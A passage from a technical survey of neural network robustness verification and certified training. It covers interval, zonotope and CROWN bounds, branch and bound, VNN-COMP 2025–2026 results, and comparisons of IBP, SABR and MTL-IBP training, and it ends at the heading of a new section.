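We can do better by keeping a formula for each hidden unit instead of two numbers. Both units are unstable, with inputs between −0.2 and 0.2. On that range the ReLU stays on or below the straight line through its endpoints, which rises from 0 to 0.2. This gives

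h₁ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1 and h₂ ≤ 0.5(x₂ − x₁) + 0.1.

When we add the two lines, the differences cancel. The output is therefore at most 0.2, which proves the claim.

Splitting into cases also proves it. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is 0 and the output is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0.2. Otherwise h₁ is 0 and the output is x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 0.2. The best current verifiers combine formulas with splitting.

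### Symbolic intervals

ReluVal, the program that checked the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, bounds each unit's value from below and above with two linear formulas in terms of the network's inputs. Suppose two units compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. With both inputs in [0.4, 0.6], IBP gives [0.8, 1.2] − [0.4, 0.6] = [0.2, 0.8]. ReluVal subtracts the formulas instead, and (x₁ + x₂) − x₁ simplifies to x₂, which gives the exact range, [0.4, 0.6].

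A stable ReLU either keeps its formulas or sets them to 0. At an unstable ReLU, ReluVal replaces the lower formula with 0 and usually the upper one with a number. In the network above, this turns both hidden units into [0, 0.2], so the result is no better than IBP's.

ReluVal then splits the input box in half along x₁. If x₁ lies in [0.4, 0.5], one hidden unit is at most 0.1 and the other at most 0.2, so the output is at most 0.3. The same bound holds for the other half. This proves the claim in exact arithmetic, but outward rounding may put the computed bound just above 0.3. Also halving the range of x₂ gives four boxes and lowers the bound to 0.2 on each.

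With n inputs, each formula has n + 1 coefficients, so the calculation takes roughly n times as long as IBP. This slowdown is minor for the five inputs of ACAS Xu but severe for a 784-pixel image, where splitting the input box is also infeasible.

### Zonotopes

AI2 and its successors store each unit as a central value plus multiples of noise symbols, as affine arithmetic does. Linear layers then lose nothing. For an unstable ReLU, AI2 cut the zonotope at zero, treated the two parts separately and enclosed the results in a new zonotope. Later analysers use two parallel lines instead. If the ReLU's input z lies in [l, u], they set λ = u/(u − l) and use

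λz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ λz − λl.

A new noise symbol represents the position between the lines. In the example, λ is 0.5 and the hidden units become

h₁ = 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.05 + 0.05ε₃,

h₂ = 0.5(x₂ − x₁) + 0.05 + 0.05ε₄,

where the symbols ε₁ and ε₂ already describe the inputs. The sum is 0.1 + 0.05ε₃ + 0.05ε₄, which gives the exact range of the output, [0, 0.2]. The form for h₁ alone goes down to −0.1, though, which is worse than IBP's bound of 0.

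A zonotope starts with one symbol per input and adds one for each unstable ReLU. With 784 input pixels and 1,000 unstable units, a unit near the output may need 1,784 coefficients, while IBP stores two numbers per unit. Graphics processors (GPUs) make this practical for many networks. Two zonotope tools, PyRAT and CORA, competed in this year's VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

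### Linear relaxations passed backwards

CROWN (Huan Zhang and colleagues, 2018) and DeepPoly (Gagandeep Singh and colleagues, 2019) bound each ReLU with one line above and one line below, both functions of its input z. For an unstable ReLU, the upper line again runs through the endpoints. The lower line is αz, where any slope α from 0 to 1 is sound.

To bound an output, the program writes it in terms of the last hidden layer and replaces each unit with one of its lines. For a lower bound, it uses the lower line where the unit's coefficient is positive and the upper line where the coefficient is negative. It repeats this backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain, and only then substitutes the bounds from the input box.

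The network from the first section shows the gain. At the input (0.6, 0.2) with a perturbation radius of 0.14, the margin of class A over class B is h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.1, where h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). The first ReLU is stable and always returns x₁ − x₂. The second has inputs in [−0.48, 0.08], so its upper line is (x₁ + x₂ − 0.52)/7. The margin is therefore at least

x₁ − x₂ − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 0.52)/7 − 0.1,

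which is lowest at x₁ = 0.46 and x₂ = 0.34, where it equals −0.06. IBP gave −0.14 and the true minimum is 0.02, so the new bound is much closer but still does not prove the claim.

The slopes of the lower lines can matter as much. For the output h₁ + h₂ of the other network, slopes of 1 for h₁ and 0 for h₂ give a lower bound of x₁ − x₂, which can be −0.2. With equal slopes, the differences cancel and the bound is 0, which is exact. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes step by step to raise the bound. Since every slope from 0 to 1 is sound, the program can stop at any point and still have a valid bound.

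One backward pass for one output takes no more work than IBP. But the line above an unstable ReLU depends on l and u, and tight values for these require separate backward passes for every hidden unit. For L layers of n units, the total is about nL/2 times the work of IBP, or 150 times for six layers of 50 units. A faster variant takes l and u from IBP and runs a backward pass only for the final output. The training method CROWN-IBP works this way, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) explain in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*.

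Engineers can use the same bounds when a neural network stands in for a slow physical simulation and quantities such as material properties are known only as ranges. The usual method finds the lowest and highest outputs by solving two optimisation problems at every point of the simulated object. In *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (Faza, Wauters and colleagues, 2026), IBP and CROWN were among the methods that took far less computation than the usual one. The IBP and CROWN bounds enclose the network's output, which may differ from the simulation's.

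### Why exact verification is hard

Exact verification of a ReLU network means deciding whether any input in a box makes the outputs violate given linear limits. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete.

The problem is in NP because a claim that a violating input exists can be checked quickly. The proof is a list of the ReLUs that are active at that input, meaning that they pass their own input on unchanged. With the list fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can quickly find a violating input that matches the list or show that there is none.

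The problem is as hard as any in NP because a network can encode a logical puzzle. Let the inputs a, b, c and so on lie in [0, 1], where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The condition "a or b or not c" becomes the hidden unit

max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)),

which is 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails. The first output is 1 minus the sum of all these units, so for true-or-false inputs it reaches 1 only if every condition holds.

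Setting every input to 1/2 would also give 1, so the network needs a second output to rule out fractions. For each input a, it adds the term

max(0, a) − max(0, 2a − 1),

which is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Some input then makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Solving such puzzles is already NP-hard, so exact verification is too.

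The proof concerns the worst case. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks that encode random puzzles of this type, with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved all of them in 2026.

### Branch and bound

The backward pass could not prove the claim because its lower bound on the margin was −0.06, but splitting the only unstable ReLU into two cases does. The input to that ReLU is x₁ + x₂ − 1. If the input is negative or zero, h₂ is 0 and the margin is x₁ − x₂ − 0.1, which is at least 0.02. If it is positive, the margin is 1.9 − x₁ − 3x₂, which is at least 0.14 on the whole box. Both bounds are above zero, so the prediction cannot change.

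Branch and bound does this repeatedly. The program keeps a list of open cases and computes a bound for each. It drops a case if the bound proves the claim. Otherwise, it chooses an unstable ReLU and splits the case into one where the ReLU is active and one where the ReLU returns 0. The program stops if it finds an actual input that violates the claim.

With k unstable ReLUs there are at most 2ᵏ final cases. The network is linear in each case, so linear programming can decide it exactly. The method is therefore complete, but it finishes in a reasonable time only if good bounds settle most cases early.

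A program can also split the input box, as ReluVal does. This works well when the network has few inputs, and with any type of layer. But if the true minimum of the margin is exactly zero, the boxes around the point where it occurs may stay undecided however small they become.

The leading complete verifier is α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led by Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois. It computes backward bounds for many cases at once on a GPU and optimises the slopes. The β in its name refers to the conditions that splitting adds. In the branch of our first example where x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the unit h₁ equals x₁ − x₂. The input box alone gives this expression a lower bound of −0.2, although the branch assumes that it isn't negative. The program may subtract β(x₁ − x₂) from this expression for any β ≥ 0, because doing so can only lower its value within the branch. With β = 1 the expression becomes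 0, which is the correct bound. The program optimises β in the same way as the slopes.

α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes, which are linear conditions that every real input meets but that exclude some impossible combinations left by the relaxation. An example is that h₁ and h₂ above cannot both be positive. In 2025 the team added a method that discards parts of a case it has already proved safe. According to the team's description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), this cut the total running time by over half when checking the stability of neural network controllers.

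Other complete tools organise the search differently. NeuralSAT uses a technique from logic solvers to record impossible combinations of ReLU cases as it finds them, so that it does not explore them again. The tools nnenum and NNV use *star sets*, which are like zonotopes but allow linear conditions on the noise symbols, so a star set can represent each side of a ReLU split exactly.

### Where plain intervals still do work

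*Mixed-integer programming* solves problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable ReLU h = max(0, z) with z in [l, u], it uses a variable δ that must be 0 or 1 and the conditions

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ and h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

If δ is 1, these constraints force h to equal z, and if δ is 0, they force h to be 0. The formulation needs sound values of l and u before the solver starts, and IBP can supply them with very little computation. With tighter values, more ReLUs can be shown to be stable and so need no δ, and the solver's intermediate bounds improve. When the solver temporarily allows δ to be a fraction, the best upper bound on h is again the line through the endpoints.

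Gowal and colleagues used this method to measure how robust their networks were. They allowed the solver ten minutes per image, then tried a linear relaxation, and counted the image as not robust if neither settled the question. They did not rely on attacks because an attack can miss images that the network misclassifies. For example, with an image of an 8 and a perturbation radius of 0.1, an attack with 200 steps and 10 restarts found nothing that changed the network's answer, but exhaustive search found an image within that radius that the network classified as a 2.

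Plain intervals also work inside branch and bound if the network has few inputs. Agate, an early-stage tool by David Shriver, proves claims only by IBP and splitting the input box. In 2026 it proved 85 of the 139 true claims about ACAS Xu. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool by Konstantin Kaulen that uses CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, proved 54. On a sentence-classification benchmark with 30 inputs, Agate proved 162 of 418 true claims and SuperSimple 161. Agate proved only seven claims on all the other benchmarks together. (It finished last with a score of zero because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid.)

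### What the verifiers can solve

VNN-COMP runs all tools on cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a claim and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers rescale the points so that every benchmark counts equally. The table shows the tools' rankings and the shares of problems they solved in the regular track. That track had 16 benchmarks with 2,699 problems in 2025 and 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems in 2026.

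| Tool | Main method | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Backward linear bounds, branch and bound | 1st, 95% | 1st, 94% |
| Vibecheck | Several kinds of bounds, branch and bound | – | 2nd, 92% |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 3rd, 78% | 3rd, 79% |
| NeuralSAT | Bounds with conflict learning | 2nd, 90% | 4th, 78% |
| NNV | Star sets | 5th, 41% | 5th, 59% |
| CORA | Zonotopes, splitting of inputs and units | 4th, 69% | 6th, 53% |
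| Bright | Backward linear bounds, branch and bound | – | 7th, 61% |
| n2v | Star sets, zonotopes and boxes | – | 8th, 50% |
| SuperSimple | Backward linear bounds without splitting | – | 9th, 46% |
| nnenum | Star sets | 6th, 59% | 11th, 41% |

In 2026, ACT came tenth, SobolBox twelfth and Agate thirteenth. The 2025 rankings use the stricter of two rules for accepting counterexamples; under the other rule, NNV and nnenum swap places. α,β-CROWN also solved all 245 problems in the 2026 extended track, which covers benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted for.

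Vibecheck, new in 2026, finished within 56 problems of the winner. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

The overall shares make verification look easier than it is. Almost a third of the 2026 problems come from the sentence-classification benchmark, whose networks have only 128 hidden units. Without it, α,β-CROWN's share falls from 94% to 91%. The results also vary widely between benchmarks:

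| 2026 benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Average time limit | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 2 min | 100% | 49% |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 100% | 76% |
| Malware detection | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 4,000 | 100 s | 100% | 99% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 80% | 17% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 89% | 18% |
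| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 62% | None |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 100% | None |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for VGG-16, some of which change only a single pixel, but fewer than two thirds of those for vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The choice of problems matters as well. For the transformers and both sets of photographs, the proposers had removed claims that a basic form of CROWN could prove. (ACT reported proofs of all 200 transformer claims, but the proposers had also removed images with known counterexamples, so this benchmark may not expose a wrong proof.)

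Finding counterexamples is much easier than finding proofs. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982.

Verification can be slow even for networks whose training makes it easier. Before the competition, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness claims about six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per claim. It left 2,994 claims, or 5%, undecided. For CIFAR-10 photographs and a radius of 2 grey levels, the undecided share rose from 6.6% to 14.3% with a wider network. For networks trained for a radius of 8 grey levels, the share was 1.3%, so a larger radius does not always make claims harder to decide.

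### Which method to try first

It makes sense to begin with a search for counterexamples, whatever the size of the network. A search takes seconds, and one valid counterexample settles the matter. If the search finds nothing, the best next step depends on the network:

| Network | First attempt at a proof | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with interval bounds | IBP | Backward linear bounds, then splitting ReLUs |
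| Up to about ten inputs | Backward linear bounds | Splitting the input box |
| A few hundred ReLUs, many inputs | Backward linear bounds with optimised slopes | Splitting ReLUs or mixed-integer programming |
| Image classifier with up to a few million parameters | Backward linear bounds with optimised slopes | Splitting ReLUs on a GPU |
| Small transformer | Backward linear bounds with optimised slopes | A verifier that can split other nonlinear functions, or a smaller radius |
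| Over 100 million parameters | IBP, or backward bounds if memory allows | Changes to fewer pixels |

These sizes are only a rough guide to whether splitting will finish. The number of unstable ReLUs at the chosen radius is a better guide, and one run of IBP or CROWN can estimate it. Splitting has a good chance of finishing if only a few dozen ReLUs are unstable, but it may make little progress, even on a GPU, if most of them are.

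When the radius is not fixed in advance, one can use binary search to look for the largest provable radius. A proof at one radius also covers all smaller ones, and a counterexample also rules out all larger ones. There is often a gap between the largest proved radius and the smallest refuted one, which more computing time may narrow.

With only a few seconds per claim, IBP and a single backward pass are the realistic choices. Branch and bound becomes feasible with one or two minutes on a GPU, and most of the competition's problems have similar time limits. If thousands of claims need checking, it saves time to run the faster methods on all of them and use branch and bound only on those still undecided. Any claim undecided at the time limit should count as unproved, as in Gowal and colleagues' measurements.

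## Training a network so that its interval bounds are tight

Interval bound propagation (IBP) proves almost nothing about a network trained without it. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) measured this on a network trained normally on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For each verification method, they plotted the share of images it could certify against the perturbation radius. The area under this curve is in effect the largest radius the method can certify for an image, averaged over all the images. On their scale, IBP had an area of 0.73, zonotopes 3.00 and CROWN 3.36, so CROWN's average radius was 4.6 times IBP's.

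Part of the problem is that ordinary networks are not robust, and no sound method can certify robustness that a network lacks. When Gowal and colleagues attacked an ordinary network trained on MNIST, its error rate was 27.72% at a radius of 0.1 and 99.57% at 0.2, where the full brightness range is 1.

A network can withstand attacks and still be hard to verify. *Adversarial training* searches for a harmful change to each training image and trains the network on the changed image. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a network this way, and it classified 98.97% of the MNIST test images correctly under attack at a radius of 0.1. Even a complete verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, could not certify any of the first ten images.

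The looseness is there before training starts. The usual rules for random starting weights suit ordinary sums, in which positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the weights shrink only in proportion to 1/√n for a unit with n inputs. Interval widths add up without cancelling, and the ReLU removes only half of the total on average, so each layer multiplies the average width by

(n/2) × (average absolute weight),

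as Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, showed. With one common starting rule, this factor is √n/4, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. Ordinary training does nothing to reduce it, because the widths do not enter the loss, the number that training tries to lower.

### How training on the bound changes the weights

Suppose two units compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the output is their sum, 2x₁. If both inputs have radius r, the output's true radius is 2r, but IBP gives 4r. Setting both weights on x₂ to zero leaves the output unchanged and lowers the IBP radius to 2r. An ordinary loss is the same for both sets of weights, but a loss that includes the IBP bounds is lower for the second.

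The true radius divided by the IBP radius measures how tight the bounds are. In this example it rises from 1/2 to 1. In a deep network without activation functions, the true radius depends on the absolute value of the product of all the weight matrices, and the IBP radius depends on the product of their absolute values. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) summarises a 2024 analysis of this ratio by Yuhao Mao and colleagues. At the start of training, the ratio falls as the network gets deeper or wider. Training with IBP raises it if the network is wide enough.

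Gowal and colleagues found that most of the filter weights in the first layer of their IBP-trained networks were close to zero. Training with IBP also switches units off, because a ReLU that always returns 0 adds no width to the bounds. It reduces the number of unstable ReLUs as well. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, Mao and colleagues found about a third as many in an IBP-trained network as in an adversarially trained one. This helps complete verifiers, because they have fewer ReLUs to split.

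### The loss and its schedules

Classifiers usually train on the *cross-entropy loss*. For logits z and correct class y, it is

ℓ(z, y) = log(1 + the sum of e^(zᵢ − z_y) over all other classes i),

which is small when the correct logit is far above the others. Gowal and colleagues also compute the loss for the worst logits that the bounds allow, ẑ, which combine the lower bound for the correct class with the upper bounds for all the others. Training minimises the weighted sum

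L = κ ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) ℓ(ẑ, y).

At the input (0.6, 0.2), the two-input network from the first section has logits of 0.4 for the correct class A and 0.1 for B, so the ordinary loss is log(1 + e^(−0.3)) ≈ 0.554. For a radius of 0.14, IBP gives a lower bound of 0.12 for A and an upper bound of 0.26 for B, so the IBP worst-case loss is log(1 + e^(0.14)) ≈ 0.766. The true worst-case loss, at a margin of 0.02, is 0.683. With two classes, a worst-case loss below log 2 ≈ 0.693 proves that the prediction cannot change. The true loss is below this limit, but IBP cannot prove the prediction safe until training changes the weights enough to bring the IBP loss below it too.

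Training on the full radius from the start fails. Gowal and colleagues tried it on MNIST with a radius of 0.4, and no network got more than 11.35% of the test images right, which is what a network would score by calling every digit a 1. They therefore start with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, and change both gradually. Training took 100,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The first 5,000 steps were ordinary training, and over the next 50,000, ε rose to its target while κ fell to 1/2 or 0, whichever gave the better result. The target was 10% above the radius they wanted to certify, because training on a somewhat larger radius often gives better results on new images.

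Each training step with interval bounds takes little computation. One pass through the MNIST training images, called an *epoch*, took 3.5 seconds for the smallest network tested, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and 8.5 for adversarial training. An earlier certified method by Eric Wong and colleagues, which used tighter bounds, took two minutes per epoch.

### The results of 2018

At the time, papers usually reported the *verified error*, which is 100% minus the certified accuracy. Gowal and colleagues lowered it from 78.22% to 67.96% for CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255 (8 grey levels), and from 19.32% to 8.05% for MNIST with a radius of 0.3. The exception was CIFAR-10 with a radius of 2/255, where their 49.98% was worse than the 46.11% of Wong and colleagues.

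On the reduced ImageNet photographs, the network's verified error was 93.87% at a radius of 1/255. It misclassified 84.04% of the unaltered photographs, compared with 48.84% for a network trained in the ordinary way.

Training had made the simple interval bounds nearly as good as an exhaustive search in two of three cases. On MNIST with a perturbation radius of 0.3, IBP alone gave a verified error of 8.21%, and mixed-integer programming lowered it only to 8.05%. On CIFAR-10, mixed-integer programming lowered the verified error from 68.44% to 67.96% at a radius of 8/255, and from 55.88% to 49.98% at 2/255.

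### Later changes and the faults they repair

Early in training the weights have not yet adapted, so the IBP bounds are very loose. CROWN-IBP, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, tightens them by adding a final backward pass of CROWN, then shifts gradually to pure IBP as ε grows. This lowered the verified error for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 to 66.94%. The backward pass has to bound a margin for every incorrect class, which is slow when there are many. A later version avoids this by bounding the loss as a whole.

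Training still took thousands of epochs. By Shi and colleagues' estimate, the original CROWN-IBP needed about 25 hours on four GPUs for CIFAR-10. They traced the long schedules to the widths that explode at the start and to the large number of units that training switches off for good. Their remedy has three parts:

- Starting weights with a standard deviation of √(2π)/n, which makes the growth factor per layer exactly 1.
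- Batch normalisation after every layer. It shifts the intervals towards zero, so fewer units are always off.
- Two extra terms in the loss while ε is growing. One penalises widths that grow from layer to layer, and the other an imbalance between units that are always on and units that are always off.

With these changes, the verified error fell to 65.03% in the best run, which took 160 epochs and less than three hours on one GPU. Averaged over five runs, the verified error was 69.43% without batch normalisation and 67.01% with it in every layer. Adding the new starting weights alone raised the error slightly, to 67.63%, but adding them together with the two loss terms lowered it to 65.58%.

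Switched-off units are not always harmful, though. Mao and colleagues found that on MNIST at 0.1, two newer methods switched off more units than IBP but had higher clean and certified accuracy.

SABR, by Müller and colleagues in 2023, addresses a different problem, that tight bounds over the whole input box restrict the weights so much that the network fits the data poorly. SABR runs an attack to find a bad input, then applies IBP only to a small box near that input. In the two-input network, the worst input is (0.46, 0.34). The box [0.46, 0.6] × [0.2, 0.34] has this point as a corner and half the original radius. The hidden unit that feeds B stays at 0 throughout this box, so IBP gives the true worst case, with a lowest margin of exactly 0.02 and a loss of 0.683. The weights do not have to change as much as they would under plain IBP.

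MTL-IBP, by De Palma and colleagues in 2024, gets a similar effect by mixing two losses over the full box:

L = (1 − α) × (loss at the input found by an attack) + α × (IBP loss).

The attack may miss the worst input, so its loss can be too low, while the IBP loss is usually too high. The setting α determines the weight of each loss. Another method, TAPS, uses IBP for the first layers and an attack for the rest, so that the two errors partly cancel.

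Melis and colleagues replace the attack loss in this mixture with one that trains the network to match a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same design. The new network learns to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on the unchanged ones. In their tests, certified accuracy was up to 5.4 percentage points higher with this method than with copying the teacher's internal features.

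The losses of these newer methods are no longer upper bounds on the true worst case. This does not weaken the final guarantee, because a sound verifier still has to check the finished network on the full box, but the check takes more computation. Kaulen and colleagues retrained published versions for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and verified them with CROWN alone. Certified accuracy was 46.3% for the SABR network and 53.2% for the IBP network. Müller and colleagues had reported 62.8% for SABR with a complete verifier. Someone who needs to certify each new input within a fraction of a second may therefore be better off with plain IBP training.

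### Why looser bounds often train better

Jovanović and colleagues tested whether it is best to train on the tightest bounds available. They trained the same networks with five kinds of bounds and certified each one with the bounds used to train it. The radius was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. "Tightness" is the area measured on the ordinarily trained network.

| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | Certified, MNIST | Certified, CIFAR-10 |
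|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| Symbolic intervals | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| IBP with a final CROWN pass | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Zonotopes | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2% | Out of memory |

Training with IBP, the loosest of the bounds, gave the best results. Symbolic intervals are never looser than IBP, so for any given weights they certify every image that IBP certifies. The best possible weights for symbolic intervals must therefore do at least as well as the best for IBP, but training with symbolic intervals did not find them.

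Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the bounds. The first is *continuity*, which means that a tiny change in a weight never makes a bound jump. In their example, x lies in [−1, 1], a unit computes x + w, and the output is max(0, x + w) + 1. For w between −1 and 1, the lowest output is 1, and IBP computes it exactly. The usual form of CROWN gives the lower line of an unstable ReLU slope 0 if the input interval extends at least as far below zero as above it, and slope 1 otherwise. As w rises past 0, the slope therefore switches from 0 to 1, and the lower bound drops from 1 to (−1 + w) + 1 = w, which is almost 0. Training follows the gradient at the current weights, and that gradient doesn't reflect the drop.

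The other property is *sensitivity*, or how complicated the bounds are as functions of the weights. If only the first layer's weights change, and they move along a line, each IBP bound is piecewise linear. Zonotopes and CROWN use the slope u/(u − l), which divides the upper bound by the difference between the bounds, and these divisions accumulate from layer to layer. For two hidden layers of 100 units, the result can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such a function may have many local optima where training gets stuck.

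The table is consistent with this explanation, but five methods are too few to separate the effects of tightness, discontinuity and sensitivity, since the tighter methods are mostly also discontinuous or sensitive. In an experiment that comes closer to testing the explanation, Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened IBP's bounds by widening the interval before every ReLU. The continuous version always moved each endpoint outward by ω. In the other versions, the shift varied between 0 and ω and jumped F times for each unit change in the endpoint, so their bounds were never looser than those of the continuous version. The table below shows the average certified accuracy on MNIST.

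| Version | ω = 0.01 | ω = 1 | ω = 2 | ω = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 85.4% | 80.0% | 73.4% | 45.4% |
| F = 1 | 85.8% | 81.8% | 78.3% | 73.8% |
| F = 100 | 86.1% | 79.9% | 68.0% | 20.1% |
| F = 1,000 | 86.1% | 57.0% | 11.3% | 11.3% |

Looseness alone does not help, because the continuous version gets steadily worse as ω grows. The version with jumps has tighter bounds and gives better results when the jumps are few, but its training collapses when there are many. This supports the claim about continuity, but adding jumps also makes the bounds steeper between them, which could disturb training too. The experiment doesn't isolate sensitivity. When Jovanović and colleagues modified other bounds to improve one property, another usually got worse, and no modified version outperformed IBP.

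The puzzle is also weaker at small radii. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10, keeping a large share of the CROWN bounds until the end of training gave better certified accuracy at 2/255, but at 8/255 the share had to fall almost to zero.

The 2024 analysis of tightness examines why such loose bounds work at all. It concludes that training makes them nearly exact, but only by constraining the weights strongly. Tightness does not seem to be the main factor in certified accuracy, however. At small radii on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues found that the networks with the highest certified accuracy had loose IBP bounds, with a tightness ratio close to zero. At large radii, the ratios were much higher and showed no clear relation to certified accuracy.

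A likely reason is that a complete verifier can make up for loose bounds at small radii, so the network can keep more freedom in its weights. This fits Gowal and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, where the solver improved on IBP by 5.9 percentage points at 2/255 but by only 0.5 at 8/255.

### What the methods achieve now

Papers on certified training used to compare their results with figures copied from earlier papers, which had relied on other verifiers and less tuning. For a 2025 benchmark, Mao and colleagues implemented the main methods in one program, corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, and tuned every method on the same seven-layer network. Almost all the methods improved, and the newer ones lost much of their advantage over the older ones. On MNIST with a perturbation radius of 0.3, the best newer method reduced the verified error of IBP by about 8% in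 the published figures and by about 2.5% after equal tuning.

The methods also fail on the same images. On MNIST with perturbations of up to 0.3, 452 of the 10,000 test images could not be certified for any of six networks trained by different methods. If the failures were independent, practically no image would fail for all six.

Kaulen and colleagues objected in 2026 that one can still learn little from a single pair of accuracies, because every method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. So they searched for each method's *Pareto front*, the set of results that no other result beats on one measure without being worse on the other. They trained 300 networks per method and benchmark, scored them with fast verifiers, and then checked the best ones with α,β-CROWN, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image.

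The table shows clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues list two networks for each method, and the 2026 figures are for the one with the higher certified accuracy.

| Benchmark and radius | Method | 2025 benchmark | 2026 re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.5% / 56.0% | 69.2% / 56.0% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.6% / 57.1% | 76.3% / 60.9% |
| | SABR | 77.9% / 63.6% | 80.2% / 64.4% |
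| | MTL-IBP | 78.8% / 64.4% | 79.9% / 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.5% / 35.3% | 51.0% / 35.4% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.3% / 32.6% | 52.5% / 34.4% |
| | SABR | 52.7% / 35.3% | 54.9% / 35.0% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.3% / 35.4% | 54.2% / 35.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.8% / 19.8% | 32.1% / 21.6% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.4% / 22.1% | 30.8% / 22.2% |
| | SABR | 30.6% / 21.0% | 40.6% / 28.9% |
| | MTL-IBP | 36.0% / 27.7% | 39.8% / 30.7% |

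Results varied by up to about half a percentage point between repeated training runs, so smaller differences mean little. By that standard, IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP are tied in certified accuracy at 8/255. The best certified accuracy at 8/255 has risen only from 32.0% in 2018 to about 35.4%. At 2/255 it has risen from about 54% to 64.5%, taking the result of Wong and colleagues as the starting point.

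The older methods do much better with careful tuning. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained almost nine points of clean accuracy and nearly four points of certified accuracy. On MNIST at 0.3, plain IBP reached 94.0% certified accuracy, slightly above the newer methods. One reason is that recent work had dropped the gradual shift from ordinary to worst-case loss, which Kaulen and colleagues found IBP and CROWN-IBP need for their best results.

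All these figures are probably too high for new images. Researchers in this field commonly choose settings using results on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing the settings. The resulting fronts were worse throughout at 2/255 and almost throughout at 8/255.

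### The price in clean accuracy

The next table compares ordinarily trained networks, as measured by Mao and colleagues, with certified networks of the same type. Each certified network is the one with the highest clean accuracy in Kaulen and colleagues' list, and SABR produced it in all four cases.

| Benchmark and radius | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, certified training | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
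| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.5% | 98.8% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.3% | 82.0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.3% | 56.1% | 34.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 48.0% | 42.1% | 27.4% |

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the share of misclassified photographs rises from 9% to 44%, and the network can be proved robust on only about a third of the test images. Whether such a loss of accuracy is unavoidable depends partly on what networks with tight interval bounds can represent.

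Adversarial training reduces accuracy less than certified training does. At 8/255, the best adversarially trained network in Mao and colleagues' benchmark had a clean accuracy of 79.0%. Under attack, it classified 42.5% of the images correctly, while no certified network exceeded 36.1%. But the verifier could prove practically nothing about the adversarially trained network, so a stronger attack may lower the 42.5% figure.

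The best training method for a user who needs proofs depends on the radius. At small radii, SABR tends to give the highest clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy, and both need a complete verifier after training. At large radii, a carefully tuned IBP network can be certified on about as many images as any other, and it is simpler to train.

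## What networks certified by intervals can represent

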